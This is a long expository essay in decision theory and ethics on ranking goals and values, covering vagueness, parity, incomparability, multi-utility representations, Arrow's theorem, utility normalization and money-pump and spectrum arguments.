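John Broome thinks that "better" lacks a precise meaning. Philosophers often model a vague word as a collection of precise meanings, or sharpenings, and count a statement as definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. On one sharpening of "better career", law might become better than music once it pays $60,000, and on another, once it pays $80,000. On every sharpening, law is better, music is better, or they are equally good, so it is definitely true that one of these three relations holds. But if law pays $70,000, none of the three definitely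 holds.

A $1,000 raise makes this legal career definitely better than it was, but not definitely better than the musical career. So the first and third premises are true only if we add the word "definitely", and then they no longer show that the careers fall outside the three usual relations.

In 1997 Broome argued that vagueness leaves no room for any other explanation. His argument depends on what he called the collapsing principle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, if it is false that y is more F than x, and not false that x is more F than y, then it is true that x is more F than y. Suppose there were a range of salaries at which it was false that the legal career was better than the musical one, false that it was worse, and false that the two were equally good. Because "better" is vague, just above that range the legal career would be a borderline case of being better,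 but definitely not worse. By the collapsing principle it would be definitely better, and so not a borderline case. The range therefore can't exist if its boundary is vague.

The philosopher Luke Elson found a counterexample to the principle. For holidays, he prefers any large country to any country that isn't large, and doesn't care about size in any other way. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is borderline. Ireland is definitely not better than France, but it isn't false that France is better than Ireland, so by the principle France is definitely better. This requires France to be definitely large. The same reasoning about France and China implies that France is definitely not large.

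Broome accepts this counterexample in his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's 2022 collection, though he calls the preference contrived and thinks the principle may hold in ordinary cases. He now relies more on a different argument, which uses Jean-Paul Sartre's case of a student in wartime France who had to choose between looking after his mother and leaving to join the Free French in Britain. The safer the journey, the stronger the case for leaving. Vagueness explains this easily, because leaving is better on more and more sharpenings as the journey gets safer. If there were a range in which all three relations were false, every journey in that range would apparently compare with staying in the same way. Broome admits that this is not conclusive, since the gradual change may have another explanation. He puts more weight on what happens when the student faces a series of choices, which raises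 the same issues as the trading sequences covered later.

Chang objects that we can settle a borderline case by stipulation. Suppose Herbert is borderline bald, and Jack and Jill must each classify him as "bald" or "not bald". They can toss a coin, and if their answers differ, they have nothing to argue about. But if they toss a coin over whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, the question is still open afterwards. In her chapter of the 2022 collection, Chang adds that this happens even when little is at stake, as when a teacher compares two children's finger paintings.

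Defenders of vagueness could reply that evaluative words are always open to argument in a way "bald" is not. Chang allows that there may be vagueness of this kind, but says its defenders would have to explain how it works. Her objection therefore shows only that "better" is not vague in quite the way "bald" is.

### Parity and incomparability

Chang thinks the careers are comparable by a fourth relation, parity, and she argues for this in two steps. The small-improvement argument shows that none of the three usual relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo in creativity. Her "chaining argument" is meant to show that the two are still comparable.

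Chang describes a series of sculptors, from Michelangelo down to a very bad one called Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the one before in a single respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. Chang holds that a small change in one respect cannot make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before. So Mozart is also comparable with the sculptor one step above Talentlessi, with the next one up, and eventually with Michelangelo.

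The chaining argument has the same form as a famous fallacy. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing enough grains does. Chang notices the resemblance but suggests that "comparable" may not be vague, because things are either comparable or not, and never more or less so. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that this defence fails and that the chaining argument relies on the word's vagueness. A sharp line between comparable and incomparable pairs wouldn't help Chang much either, because one small step could cross it, and the intuition that no step does so would be wrong.

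Chang also limits her principle to cases in which we can balance one respect against another. Some economists have held that we cannot compare different people's well-being, and that one situation is better than another only if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Suppose that in one situation your well-being is 10 and mine is 9, and in another yours is 9 and mine is 10. On this view, neither situation is better. If your well-being in the second rises from 9 to 10, the second becomes better than the first, so one small change has made the two comparable. The case for parity between goals therefore depends on whether more of one kind of value can make up for less of another.

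Raz himself thought that no positive relation holds between the careers. A positive relation, such as "better than", describes how two things compare, whereas "not better than" only rules out one way they could compare. One of his reasons was that part of being a good husband or wife is refusing even to consider trading time together for money. That may be a good reason not to make the comparison, but it doesn't show that the comparison has no answer.

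The main difficulty for Raz is that extreme examples of the same kinds of thing are easy to compare. Mozart was more creative than Talentlessi, so the difference between music and sculpture can't make comparison impossible. Raz could say that sculptors stop being comparable with Mozart somewhere between Talentlessi and Michelangelo. He would then have to accept either that one small improvement ends comparability or that the boundary is vague. Since the collapsing principle has counterexamples, he can accept a vague boundary without giving up incomparability.

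### Parity as permission to prefer either

Rabinowicz (2008), in *Value Relations*, explains parity in terms of the preferences it is rational to have. One thing is better than another if rationality requires us to prefer it, and two things are on a par if rationality permits us to prefer either. So if law and music are on a par, one reasonable person may prefer law and another music. Everyone must prefer the better-paid legal career to the original, but a person who prefers music may still prefer it after the pay rise. All three premises of the small-improvement argument are therefore true.

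A person comparing two things can prefer the first, prefer the second, be indifferent, or have no settled preference. At least one of these four attitudes must be permissible, and any combination of them might be, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible relations between two things. They are equally good if only indifference is permissible, and incomparable if only having no settled preference is permissible. Parity and incomparability are different relations on this analysis, and both could exist.

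Rabinowicz (2012), in *Value relations revisited*, concedes that the original model faces several objections and tries to avoid them by redefining preference. As Broome describes the change, preferring one thing to another now means favouring it more. Johan Gustafsson proposes instead that things are on a par if we are required to regard them as on a par, which would make parity an attitude as well as a relation between values.

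On this analysis, how many goals are on a par depends on the dispute between Parfit and Hume. If Parfit is right about pain on future Tuesdays, rationality may require us to prefer some goals to others. If Hume is right that reason makes no demands on our ends, we are free to prefer either of almost any two goals, so almost all goals would be on a par.

### Numbers for a ranking with gaps

Suppose again that each goal has a score for knowledge and a score for happiness, and that one goal is at least as good as another exactly when it scores at least as high on both. Goal A scores (3, 1), goal B scores (1, 3) and goal A+ scores (3.5, 1). A+ is then better than A. B brings more happiness but less knowledge than either A or A+, so it is not better than, worse than or equally good as either of them. The relation is transitive but not complete, so it is a partial ranking.

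No single utility function can represent this ranking, because the ranking is not complete. Giving unranked goals equal numbers doesn't solve the problem. A and A+ would both need the same number as B, and so the same number as each other, even though A+ is better than A. The rule for the tea drinker, which ignores differences below a threshold, works for these three goals. It fails if we add a goal that scores (4, 1), because there are then three goals, each better than the last, that are all unranked against B.

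Two functions are enough if we count one goal as at least as good as another only when it scores at least as high on both. Let u be the score for knowledge and v the score for happiness. Then X ≽ Y exactly when u(X) ≥ u(Y) and v(X) ≥ v(Y).

| Goal | u (knowledge) | v (happiness) | u + v | u + 2v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| A+ | 3.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

Economists call a set of functions used in this way a multi-utility representation, and every partial ranking has one. To construct it, we can reuse the ones and zeros from Mandler's proof that every ranking has a vector utility. For each item z, one function gives 1 to everything at least as good as z and 0 to everything else. If X ≽ Y, transitivity again ensures that no function gives Y a higher number than X. If X is not at least as good as Y, the function for Y gives Y a 1 and X a 0. Mandler compares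 the digits in dictionary order, which ranks every pair, but here X counts as at least as good as Y only if every function gives X at least as high a number as Y.

The functions can also represent different ways of weighing the criteria. Suppose knowledge may have any weight from 0.4 to 0.6, with happiness getting the rest. With a weight of 0.4 on knowledge, A is worth 1.8, A+ is worth 2 and B is worth 2.2, so B is best. With a weight of 0.6, they are worth 2.2, 2.5 and 1.8, so B is worst. B therefore can't be ranked against A or A+, and both gaps remain. If the weight must be between 0.45 and 0.55, A and B still can't be ranked, but A+ is better than B on every function. The wider the range of acceptable weights, the larger an improvement must be to close the gap.

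Rabinowicz could interpret a set of utility functions as the weights that a reasonable person may use, Broome as ways of making the vague word "better" precise, and Regan as all the weights that might be correct for all we know. The mathematics is the same in each case, so finding a set of functions that fits our judgements is not evidence for one interpretation over another.

The set built from ones and zeros may be very large, and its functions have jumps. Efe Ok (2002) found conditions under which a finite number of better-behaved functions is enough, provided that the preferences are not too incomplete. Özgür Evren and Ok (2011) proved that a set of continuous functions represents the relation "at least as good as" if the outcomes form a closed region of ordinary space and the relation still holds in the limit whenever it holds all along two converging sequences of outcomes. They also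 showed, under weaker continuity conditions, that n functions are enough if no more than n outcomes can all be unranked against each other. These functions may have jumps, but only in one direction. Among A, B and A+, at most two goals are unranked against each other, so two functions are enough.

Similar results hold for lotteries. Robert Aumann (1962) dropped completeness from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and proved that, with a suitable continuity condition, there is still a utility function that gives the higher expected utility to the preferred lottery whenever the agent prefers one to another. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Ok (2004) proved a stronger theorem. If the preferences satisfy independence and a stronger form of continuity, there is a set of utility functions such that the agent finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set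 gives it at least as high an expected utility.

Aumann's function always gives a preferred option a higher number, but a higher number doesn't guarantee a preference. Marcel Richter and Bezalel Peleg studied functions of this kind for preferences without lotteries, and economists now name them after both. The sum u + v in the table is an example. It is always higher for a better goal, but it is also higher for A+ than for B and equal for A and B, although neither pair is ranked. The function u + 2v also gives better goals higher numbers, yet it puts B far ahead. A person who saw only one of these columns could not work out which pairs were unranked.

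An agent that always maximizes a one-way function will never choose an option when a better one is available. But it will behave as though it had a complete ranking, so the gaps in its actual ranking won't affect its choices.

### Choosing without a best option

If A, A+ and B are all available, none of them is at least as good as both of the others, so no choice satisfies a rule that requires such an option. Sen proposed that a choice is rational as long as no available option is better. Under that rule, A+ and B are both acceptable, and A is not. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) conclude that arguments like Raz's need not threaten the possibility of rational choice.

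Sen's rule doesn't settle what to do under uncertainty. Caspar Hare (2010) described a problem now known as opaque sweetening. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide which of two closed boxes gets prize A, puts prize B in the other, and then adds a small bonus to the left box. You know all this, but not how the coin landed. Suppose the prizes have the same scores as the goals above, and the bonus adds 0.5 to the first score. B with the bonus, called B+, then scores (1.5, 3).

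| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | A+ | B+ |
| Right box | B | A |

Hare says you should take the left box because each box is equally likely to contain A or B, and the left one also has the bonus. The theorem about sets of utility functions gives the same answer. On the first criterion, the left box has an expected score of (3.5 + 1.5)/2 = 2.5, and the right box has (1 + 3)/2 = 2. On the second criterion, both have 2. The left box is therefore at least as good on every function and better on one.

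Others, including Miriam Schoenfield, Adam Bales and colleagues, and Ryan Doody, think you may take either box. If the coin landed heads, the choice is between A+ and B, and if it landed tails, the choice is between B+ and A. In both cases, neither option is better. You therefore know in advance that if you looked inside the boxes, you would have no reason to prefer the left one, and it is hard to see why not looking should give you a reason.

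The two answers conflict once we add a third box, which contains A if the coin landed heads and B if it landed tails, with no bonus. The left box is better than the third however the coin landed. The third box offers the same prizes as the right box, with the same probabilities. If that makes the third and right boxes equally good, the left box must be better than the right one. So anyone who thinks you may take either the left or the right box must reject at least one of three claims: that only the probabilities of the prizes matter, that "better than" is transitive, or that an option is better if it is better however the coin lands. Doody has since argued, in the 2022 collection, that no plausible theory for agents with gaps in their preferences can keep both transitivity and a principle like the third.

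The answer also depends on why we can't rank A against B. If we merely don't know which is better, the left box has a higher expected value on every ranking that might be correct. If "better" is vague, the left box has a higher expected value on every way of making the word precise. Rabinowicz argues in the same collection that one option can be better in a case like this even if the prizes are on a par. He leaves open whether this is still possible if they are incomparable.

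## The view that goals can be ranked only by a chosen standard

Raz and Regan disagree about whether the ranking of valuable things has gaps, but both think there is a ranking. The remaining view is that goals have no ranking until someone chooses a standard for comparing them. On this view, "Mira's goal is better than Tom's" is like "Berlin is further away than Paris", which is true measured from London, false measured from Warsaw, and neither true nor false until we specify where to measure from.

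People who hold this view accept that we can put goals in order. If we write the six strict rankings of Mira's three cities on six cards, we can lay the cards out in 720 ways, and every layout is a linear order of the goals. Any set of goals, however large, has a linear order if we accept the axiom of choice. According to this axiom, there is a way to pick one member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even if nobody can state a rule for picking. *A Gentle Introduction to the Axiom of Choice* (2025) traces the subject to Cantor, who proposed in 1883 that every set has a well-ordering, which is a linear order in which every non-empty part has a first member. In 1904 Ernst Zermelo derived this from the axiom, and the result is called the well-ordering theorem. The argument for vector utilities also used this theorem.

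So there are plenty of linear orders of goals. The claim is that none of them is the correct one apart from a standard.

### Relabelling the outcomes

A rule for comparing goals is neutral if it ranks them by their form alone, ignoring which outcome is which. If a neutral rule ranks one goal above another, it must still do so after we rename the outcomes in the same way in both. Voting theorists apply the same condition to elections: if we swap two candidates' names on every ballot, the names should also swap in the result.

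If the only options are Cardiff and Bangkok, there are two strict goals, "Cardiff above Bangkok" and "Bangkok above Cardiff". Suppose a neutral rule ranks the first goal higher. Swapping the cities' names turns each goal into the other, so the rule must also rank the second goal higher. It cannot do both, so it ranks neither goal above the other.

With three cities, it may take more than one step to get back to the original goal. Mira's goal is CBA (Cardiff, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam). Suppose a neutral rule puts it above BAC. We can turn CBA into BAC by replacing Cardiff with Bangkok, Bangkok with Amsterdam and Amsterdam with Cardiff. The same replacements turn BAC into ACB, and ACB back into CBA. Since the rule is neutral, it must also put BAC above ACB, and ACB above CBA. By transitivity, CBA is then above itself, which is impossible.

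The proof works for any finite number of outcomes. Given two strict rankings P and Q, let σ be the relabelling that replaces the outcome in each place in P with the outcome in the same place in Q, so that σP = Q. If a neutral rule puts P above σP, it also puts σP above σ²P, σ²P above σ³P, and so on. Repeating σ moves each outcome round a finite loop, so after some number m of repeats every outcome is back where it began and σᵐP = P. The rule therefore puts P above itself. The proof doesn't extend to infinitely many outcomes, because repeating a relabelling may then never lead back to the original ranking.

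A neutral rule can still make some comparisons if goals may contain ties. The thirteen rankings of three cities fall into four groups: six strict rankings, three with a tie for first place, three with a tie for last place, and total indifference. Relabelling the cities never moves a ranking from one group to another, so a neutral rule could, for example, put all the strict rankings above total indifference. Within a group, it must leave every pair tied or uncompared, so it cannot rank Mira's goal above Tom's.

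A neutral rule can distinguish between more goals when they also include preferences over lotteries. Mira's utilities for her cities are 1, 0.7 and 0, and relabelling the cities gives five other goals with the same three numbers. A neutral rule can't rank any of these six above another. But it could rank all six above Lena's goal, which has utilities of 1, 0.2 and 0, because their middle outcome is closer to the top. Such a rule compares only the utility numbers and ignores which outcomes they are assigned to.

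### Goals on a circle

By the theorem about lotteries, the zero and unit of Mira's utilities are arbitrary, so many lists of numbers describe the same goal. *Geometry on the Utility Space* (Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues, 2015) studies the set of goals with each goal counted only once. We can fix the zero by subtracting the average, so that the utilities add up to 0, and fix the unit by scaling them so that their squares add up to 1. Mira's utilities become 0.60, 0.18 and −0.78, and Lena's become 0.80, −0.27 and −0.53.

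A list of three numbers is a point in ordinary space. The lists that add up to 0 form a plane, and those whose squares also add up to 1 form a circle in that plane. With n outcomes, the goals form a sphere of dimension n − 2, because fixing the zero and fixing the unit each remove one dimension. Two outcomes give two points, and four give the surface of an ordinary ball. Total indifference is a separate point, since no scaling can make the squares of a list of zeros add up to 1.

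For three cities, each strict ranking takes up a sixth of the circle, and the six points between these arcs are the goals with a tie for first or last place. Including total indifference, there are thirteen possible rankings. Mira and Lena are on the same arc, about 32° apart. The point opposite Mira is the goal of someone with her preferences reversed, who prefers Amsterdam to Bangkok and Bangkok to Cardiff with the same relative strengths.

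If we give every goal on the circle a continuous score, so that a slight change in a goal changes its score only slightly, then some goal has the same score as its exact reverse. To prove this, let d be the score of a goal minus the score of its reverse. If d is 0 at Mira's goal, then her goal and its reverse have the same score. If d is not 0 there, it has the opposite sign at the reverse of her goal, because the same two scores are subtracted in the opposite order. Since d changes continuously as we move half-way round the circle from her goal to its reverse, it must be 0 somewhere on the way. The same proof works for more than three outcomes, since we can draw a circle on the sphere through any goal and its reverse.

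A continuous score therefore cannot give every goal its own number. We could get a linear order by cutting the circle and measuring how far round each goal is from the cut. But then two almost identical goals on either side of the cut would be at opposite ends of the order, and someone would have to decide where to cut.

Durand and colleagues also measure how far apart goals are. They require that relabelling the outcomes leaves all distances unchanged, and that if two goals rank a pair of lotteries the same way, so does every goal on the shortest path between them. With four or more outcomes, only distance along the surface of a sphere meets both requirements. These distances alone don't rank goals from worse to better, because a sphere has no top until we choose a point to be one.

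### What a realist rejects

A realist about goals, such as Parfit, would reject the assumption that a rule should treat all outcomes alike. Agony and a mild ache are not interchangeable, so swapping their labels changes what the goal is about. Durand and colleagues make the assumption only for cases like voting, where fairness requires treating the candidates equally. They note that sums of money have a natural order independent of anyone's preferences, and that a model should use such information when it exists.

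The result about scores isn't a serious problem for a realist either. It implies only that some goal is exactly as good as its reverse, which seems harmless if the goal is, say, a ranking of three equally pleasant cities.

The relabelling proof shows that no purely formal property, such as consistency, can justify preferring one strict ranking of a finite list to another, but it doesn't refute the view that there is one true ranking of goals. Anyone who prefers one ranking must treat some outcomes differently from others, and the dispute is about the basis for doing so. Parfit would find that basis in the outcomes themselves, while Hume would find it in human feeling. Those who think we must choose a standard hold that the choice itself provides the basis.

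### Ranking goals by someone's preferences

One standard is how well a particular person would do if others acted on their goals. Suppose someone else will book Mira's holiday and will pick their own favourite from the cities available. Amsterdam and Bangkok always have rooms, but Cardiff has a 20% chance of being sold out. If the booker's goal is CBA, Mira's expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94. If it is CAB, her expected utility is 0.8, because she ends up in Amsterdam whenever Cardiff is full. If it is BCA or BAC, she gets Bangkok for certain, which is worth 0.7. A booker who likes Amsterdam best gives her 0.

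These numbers rank the six goals, with ties. Tom's preferences would give a different ranking. Mira's ranking also depends on the options. If the chance that Cardiff is sold out rises above 30%, BCA becomes better for her than CAB. She may also care about other people's goals apart from their effects, like the wife who wants her husband to want to wash the dishes.

### Ranking goals by agreement

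We could instead rank goals by how closely they agree with a reference goal. A common measure of agreement is Kendall's tau. For two strict rankings of the same outcomes, tau is the number of pairs of outcomes they put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1 and exact reverses score −1. Some writers on AI have proposed applying tau to rankings of possible futures to measure how well a machine's goals match a person's.

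If the reference ranking is ABCD, then ABDC orders five of the six pairs the same way and reverses only C and D, so its tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. BACD reverses only A and B, so it also scores 0.67. The two goals tie, although they order two of the six pairs differently from each other. The 24 strict rankings of four outcomes have only seven possible scores, and six of the rankings score exactly 0.

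Tau counts every pair equally, which may not suit the person whose goal is the reference. If all four outcomes are available, an agent with the goal ABDC will choose A, which is what she wants, while an agent with the goal BACD will choose B. She probably would not consider the two goals equally good.

The scores also depend on how finely we divide the outcomes. Suppose D is a trip to Dublin, and we split it into a trip by ferry and a trip by plane, with everyone preferring the ferry. There are now ten pairs of outcomes. The goal that puts both Dublin trips above C disagrees with the reference about two pairs and scores 0.6, while the goal that puts B above A disagrees about one and scores 0.8. The split has broken the tie between these two goals without changing anyone's preferences.

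Unlike tau, the angle between two goals on the circle depends on strength of preference. Mira's and Lena's goals have a tau of 1 but are 32° apart. If we rank goals by their angle from Mira's, one goal ties with its own reverse, as the proof about scores requires, because both are 90° from hers. That goal has utilities of 1 for Cardiff, about 0.76 for Amsterdam and 0 for Bangkok.

### Ranking goals by simplicity

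Simplicity doesn't seem to depend on anyone's preferences. One way to measure a goal's simplicity is by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Maximizing the number of paperclips, for example, can probably be described by a shorter program than helping people to live well.

The length of a goal's description depends on the programming language. Given any two goals, G and H, and any language whose programs are strings of ones and zeros, we can make a new language in which the single digit 1 describes G and every program from the old language begins with an extra 0. G is then simpler than H, and letting 1 describe H instead reverses the order. So we can put any two goals in either order by choosing the language.

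Kolmogorov's defence was that the choice of language matters less when differences are large. We can translate any program from one language into another by adding a fixed piece of code that interprets the first language, so the two languages' measures never differ by more than a constant. They can order two goals differently only when the goals' lengths are within twice that constant of each other. But the constant can be as large as we like if we choose a strange enough language, and we would need a reason to call one language natural and another strange. A language also gives shorter names to some outcomes than to others, which is how this standard avoids the relabelling proof.

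Even with a natural choice of programming language, ranking goals by simplicity gives odd results. Adding a minus sign to a program that describes a goal makes it describe the opposite goal, so spreading happiness and spreading misery are almost equally simple. There are also only countably many programs, but uncountably many goals if the list of outcomes is infinite. Most goals then have no finite description and tie for last place.

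### Combining several standards

To avoid favouring one standard, we might try to combine several. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem limits how we can do this if each standard provides only a ranking. Suppose three standards rank the goals F, G and H as FGH, GHF and HFG. A majority of the standards put F above G, G above H, and H above F, so majority rule gives a cycle. Arrow proved that the problem isn't limited to majority rule. Suppose that a combined ranking must put one goal above another whenever all the standards do, and that its order of any two goals must depend only on how the standards rank those two. If there are three or more goals, and the standards may rank them in any way, the only rules that always give a ranking are those that follow one particular standard whenever it ranks one goal above another, regardless of the other standards. *The Non-Orientable Topology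 of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) states that, for three strictly ranked alternatives, a rule that meets the other conditions but doesn't follow a single standard in this way must produce a cycle for some set of rankings.

Another approach is to combine several people's goals into one compromise goal and rank goals by how close they are to it. Graciela Chichilnisky found an obstacle to this around 1980. *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (Miku, 2022) describes her result for two people whose preferences are points on a circle. No continuous rule for merging the two points into one both treats the people alike and gives back their shared goal when they agree.

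Suppose such a rule existed. If the first person's goal moves once round the circle while the second person's stays fixed, the merged goal changes continuously and ends where it started, so it goes round some whole number of times, k. Because the rule treats both people alike, moving only the second person's goal also takes the merged goal round k times. Moving both goals round together therefore takes it round 2k times. But if the two people agree throughout, the merged goal must go round exactly once with them, so 2k would have to equal 1, which is impossible for a whole number k.

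The proof works only if goals can go all the way round the circle. According to *A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains* (2026), Chichilnisky and Geoffrey Heal showed in 1983 that the obstacle essentially disappears exactly when the space of goals is contractible, meaning that we can shrink it to a point without leaving it. An arc is contractible, unlike a full circle. Combining goals is easiest for people who already agree about a lot. Mira and Lena agree about the best and worst cities, so they could merge their goals by averaging their utilities for Bangkok, 0.7 and 0.2, to get 0.45.

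### Adding up strengths of preference

Arrow's conditions exclude information about how strongly people prefer one thing to another. With that information, we might add up everyone's utilities, but the total would depend on which unit we chose for each person, because those units are arbitrary.

The economist Lionel Robbins explained his doubts about comparing different people's utility in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a 1938 comment. He recalled a story about a Brahmin who rejected Bentham's utilitarianism because he thought himself ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he didn't think scientific methods could resolve the disagreement. He thought policymakers should count people equally, but as an ethical assumption, not as a finding of economics. Later economists often took him to mean that comparisons between people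 are meaningless, but an article on Mises Wire points out that he didn't say this.

John Harsanyi tried to give a better justification for adding up individual utilities in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He accepted that Pareto's followers had discredited the older idea of adding up measurable happiness. He assumed that each person's preferences and society's preferences all satisfy the axioms for lotteries, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone in it is. From these assumptions he proved that society's utility function is a weighted sum of the individual ones.

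The theorem doesn't determine the weights. If we double all of one person's utilities and halve her weight, society's preferences are unchanged, so a weight means nothing until we have chosen a unit. Harsanyi thought we could compare people's utilities by imagining ourselves in their place, with their tastes. That may be how we do it in practice, but two people who imagine different things have no agreed way to settle who is right.

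In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) work out what a common unit of utility would have to be. Their unit is a change that we could make in any situation, such as giving everyone an extra pound. People's utilities are comparable if the same amount of this change always adds the same number to each person's utility. They prove that if utilities are comparable, a planner who otherwise follows Arrow's conditions and treats everyone alike must add up everyone's utilities.

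But there may be several such units, and they can give different answers. In an invented example, Ana would always pay £10 for an extra hour of free time, and Ben would always pay £30. A reform would give Ana £20 and cost Ben £30. In pounds, the reform does £10 more harm than good. In hours, Ana gains two and Ben loses one, so the reform does more good than harm. An extra pound for everyone and an extra hour for everyone are both legitimate units, and Caradonna and Raines accept that choosing between them requires further economic or ethical considerations.

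A common unit has to be something that everyone wants more of, so Mira has none in common with a person whose goal is the exact reverse of hers. When preferences over lotteries are varied enough, Caradonna and Raines find that the only possible totals are of three kinds, or mixtures of them. One is Harsanyi's weighted sum, another gives everyone's utilities the same range before adding them, and the third multiplies utilities instead of adding them.

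### Giving everyone an equal say

A rule that puts different people's utilities on one scale is called a normalization. The best-known one sets each person's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1. Dhillon and Mertens proved in *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999) that adding up utilities on this scale is the only method that satisfies a weakened version of Arrow's conditions. Their main change to the conditions lets strength of preference affect the result.

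Philosophers face the same problem when they are unsure which moral theory is true. Suppose we could quadruple the population, but doing so would halve average wellbeing. Doing so is wrong according to average utilitarianism, and not doing so is wrong according to total utilitarianism. To weigh one wrong against the other, we need a common scale for the two theories. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord compare several ways of providing one, each of which makes some statistic the same for every theory or person.

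Suppose Ana and Ben are choosing among four restaurants. Ana's utilities are 1, 0.05, 0 and 0, and Ben's are 0, 1, 1 and 0. The table shows the totals for the first two restaurants after dividing each person's utilities by the statistic in the left column. The other two restaurants never have the highest total.

| Statistic made equal | First restaurant | Second restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst (range) | 1.00 | 1.05 |
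| Best minus average | 1.36 | 2.07 |
| Average minus worst | 3.81 | 2.19 |
| Standard deviation | 2.35 | 2.12 |
| Average distance from the median | 3.81 | 2.19 |
| Average difference between two options | 1.97 | 1.60 |

Ana and Ben should go to the second restaurant if their utilities are scaled to have equal ranges, but to the first if they are scaled to have equal standard deviations (or, equivalently, equal variances). Ana cares almost entirely about one restaurant, so when the ranges are equal, her utilities have a smaller standard deviation than Ben's. Equalizing the standard deviations therefore increases her influence.

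Amartya Sen and Andrew Sepielli have objected that choosing equal ranges is arbitrary. Sen suggested a rule equivalent to the one in the third row as an equally symmetrical alternative, and Sepielli asked why we shouldn't use the one in the second. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that we can judge the rules by whether they give each theory equal influence. If a few options are terrible and the rest about equally good on one theory, and another theory is its mirror image, the two should have the same influence, but the rules in the second and third rows each favour one of them.

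Their argument against equal ranges uses the example of Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism and 1% confident in an absolutist theory that forbids all lying. The best and worst possibilities for the utilitarian theory are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony. If both theories have the same range, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. Sophie then must not lie to a murderer at her door to save her family, even if her confidence in the absolutist theory falls to 0.000001%.

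Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour equal variances. In one argument, they measure a theory's influence by how far its utilities are from giving every option the same value. If we use straight-line distance, theories with equal influence have equal variances. But if distance is the sum of the differences along each coordinate, the same argument supports the fifth row, and if distance is the largest of those differences, it supports equal ranges. They admit that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right choice. Another of their arguments, based on each theory's power to affect a vote, supports either equal variances or the last row, depending on whether we count how much the theory has at stake.

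Equalizing variances amounts to putting every goal on the sphere that Durand and colleagues describe, then adding the arrows from the centre to those points. Two exactly opposite goals cancel out, which leaves total indifference. A tiny change in either goal then determines the whole result. The method is therefore discontinuous at opposite goals, and Chichilnisky's theorem implies that it must fail in some way.

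Every rule in the table also depends on which options we include. Suppose a fifth restaurant opens. Ana gives it a utility of 0 and Ben gives it −1, so both prefer the second restaurant to it. Ben's utilities now have a range of 2, and equalizing the ranges turns them into 0.5, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. The first restaurant's total rises to 1.5 while the second's stays at 1.05, so adding a restaurant that neither of them would choose has changed where they should eat. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that Arrow had already seen this problem in 1951.

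Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would avoid such changes by fixing the scale once, using all the options the person might ever face, each weighted by how likely it seemed before she had any evidence. They also show that adjusting the scale separately for each decision can lead to cycles, with A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. But people may start with different probabilities, which will give them different scales.

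They disagree among themselves about whether an equal say bears on how theories really compare or is only a fair way to reach a decision. A collaborator on the project writes in the blog post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the search for a principled normalization in a certain sense failed. The post adds that, apart from dictatorship, every normalization that respects unanimous preferences is affected by irrelevant options and can be manipulated by lying. With equal ranges, for instance, Ana could turn Ben's narrow win among the original four restaurants into a tie by claiming to like the second no better than the worst.

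## Whether an agent without a single ranking can be exploited

The theorems about utility functions show that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, a utility function can represent them. No such function exists for an agent whose preferences contain a cycle or a gap, but it takes a further argument to show that anything is wrong with that agent. The usual argument is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less than it began with.

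### How preferences come to run in a circle

Suppose Mira is choosing between three flats, X, Y and Z. From best to worst, she ranks them XYZ on rent, YZX on size and ZXY on distance from work. She compares two flats at a time and prefers the one that wins on more criteria. X beats Y on rent and distance, Y beats Z on rent and size, and Z beats X on size and distance. Majority voting among three standards produced the same cycle between goals, but here it arises within one person.

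Each criterion ranks the flats from first to third, so the cycle must come from how she combines the criteria. She counts how many criteria favour a flat and ignores by how much. If she scored each flat on each criterion and added the scores, any scores would produce a ranking, because the totals are numbers and can be put in order. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 for first, second and third place, every flat would total 3, and the cycle would become a three-way tie.

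Preferences can form a cycle with only two criteria if which one matters more depends on how much the options differ. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes an academic in 1955 who could be a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. She will give up $500 for the next title up, but not $1,000 for two. So she prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full.

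### Whether "better than" can run in a circle

Mira could find a better method of choosing flats. Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin think that no method would remove some cycles, because the relation "better than" itself runs in a circle. In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) calls the argument for this view a spectrum argument. *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* quotes a version that starts with two years of excruciating torture. Each later pain is slightly milder but lasts twice as long as the one before, and the series ends with the discomfort of a hangnail. Suppose the intensity starts at 100 and falls by one point at each step.

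| Step | Intensity | Duration in years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2 |
| 1 | 99 | 4 |
| 2 | 98 | 8 |
| 10 | 90 | 2,048 |
| 99 | 1 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

Each pain seems worse than the one before. If "worse than" is transitive, the hangnail is worse than the torture. Temkin finds this unbelievable, however long the hangnail lasts, and concludes that "worse than" is not transitive.

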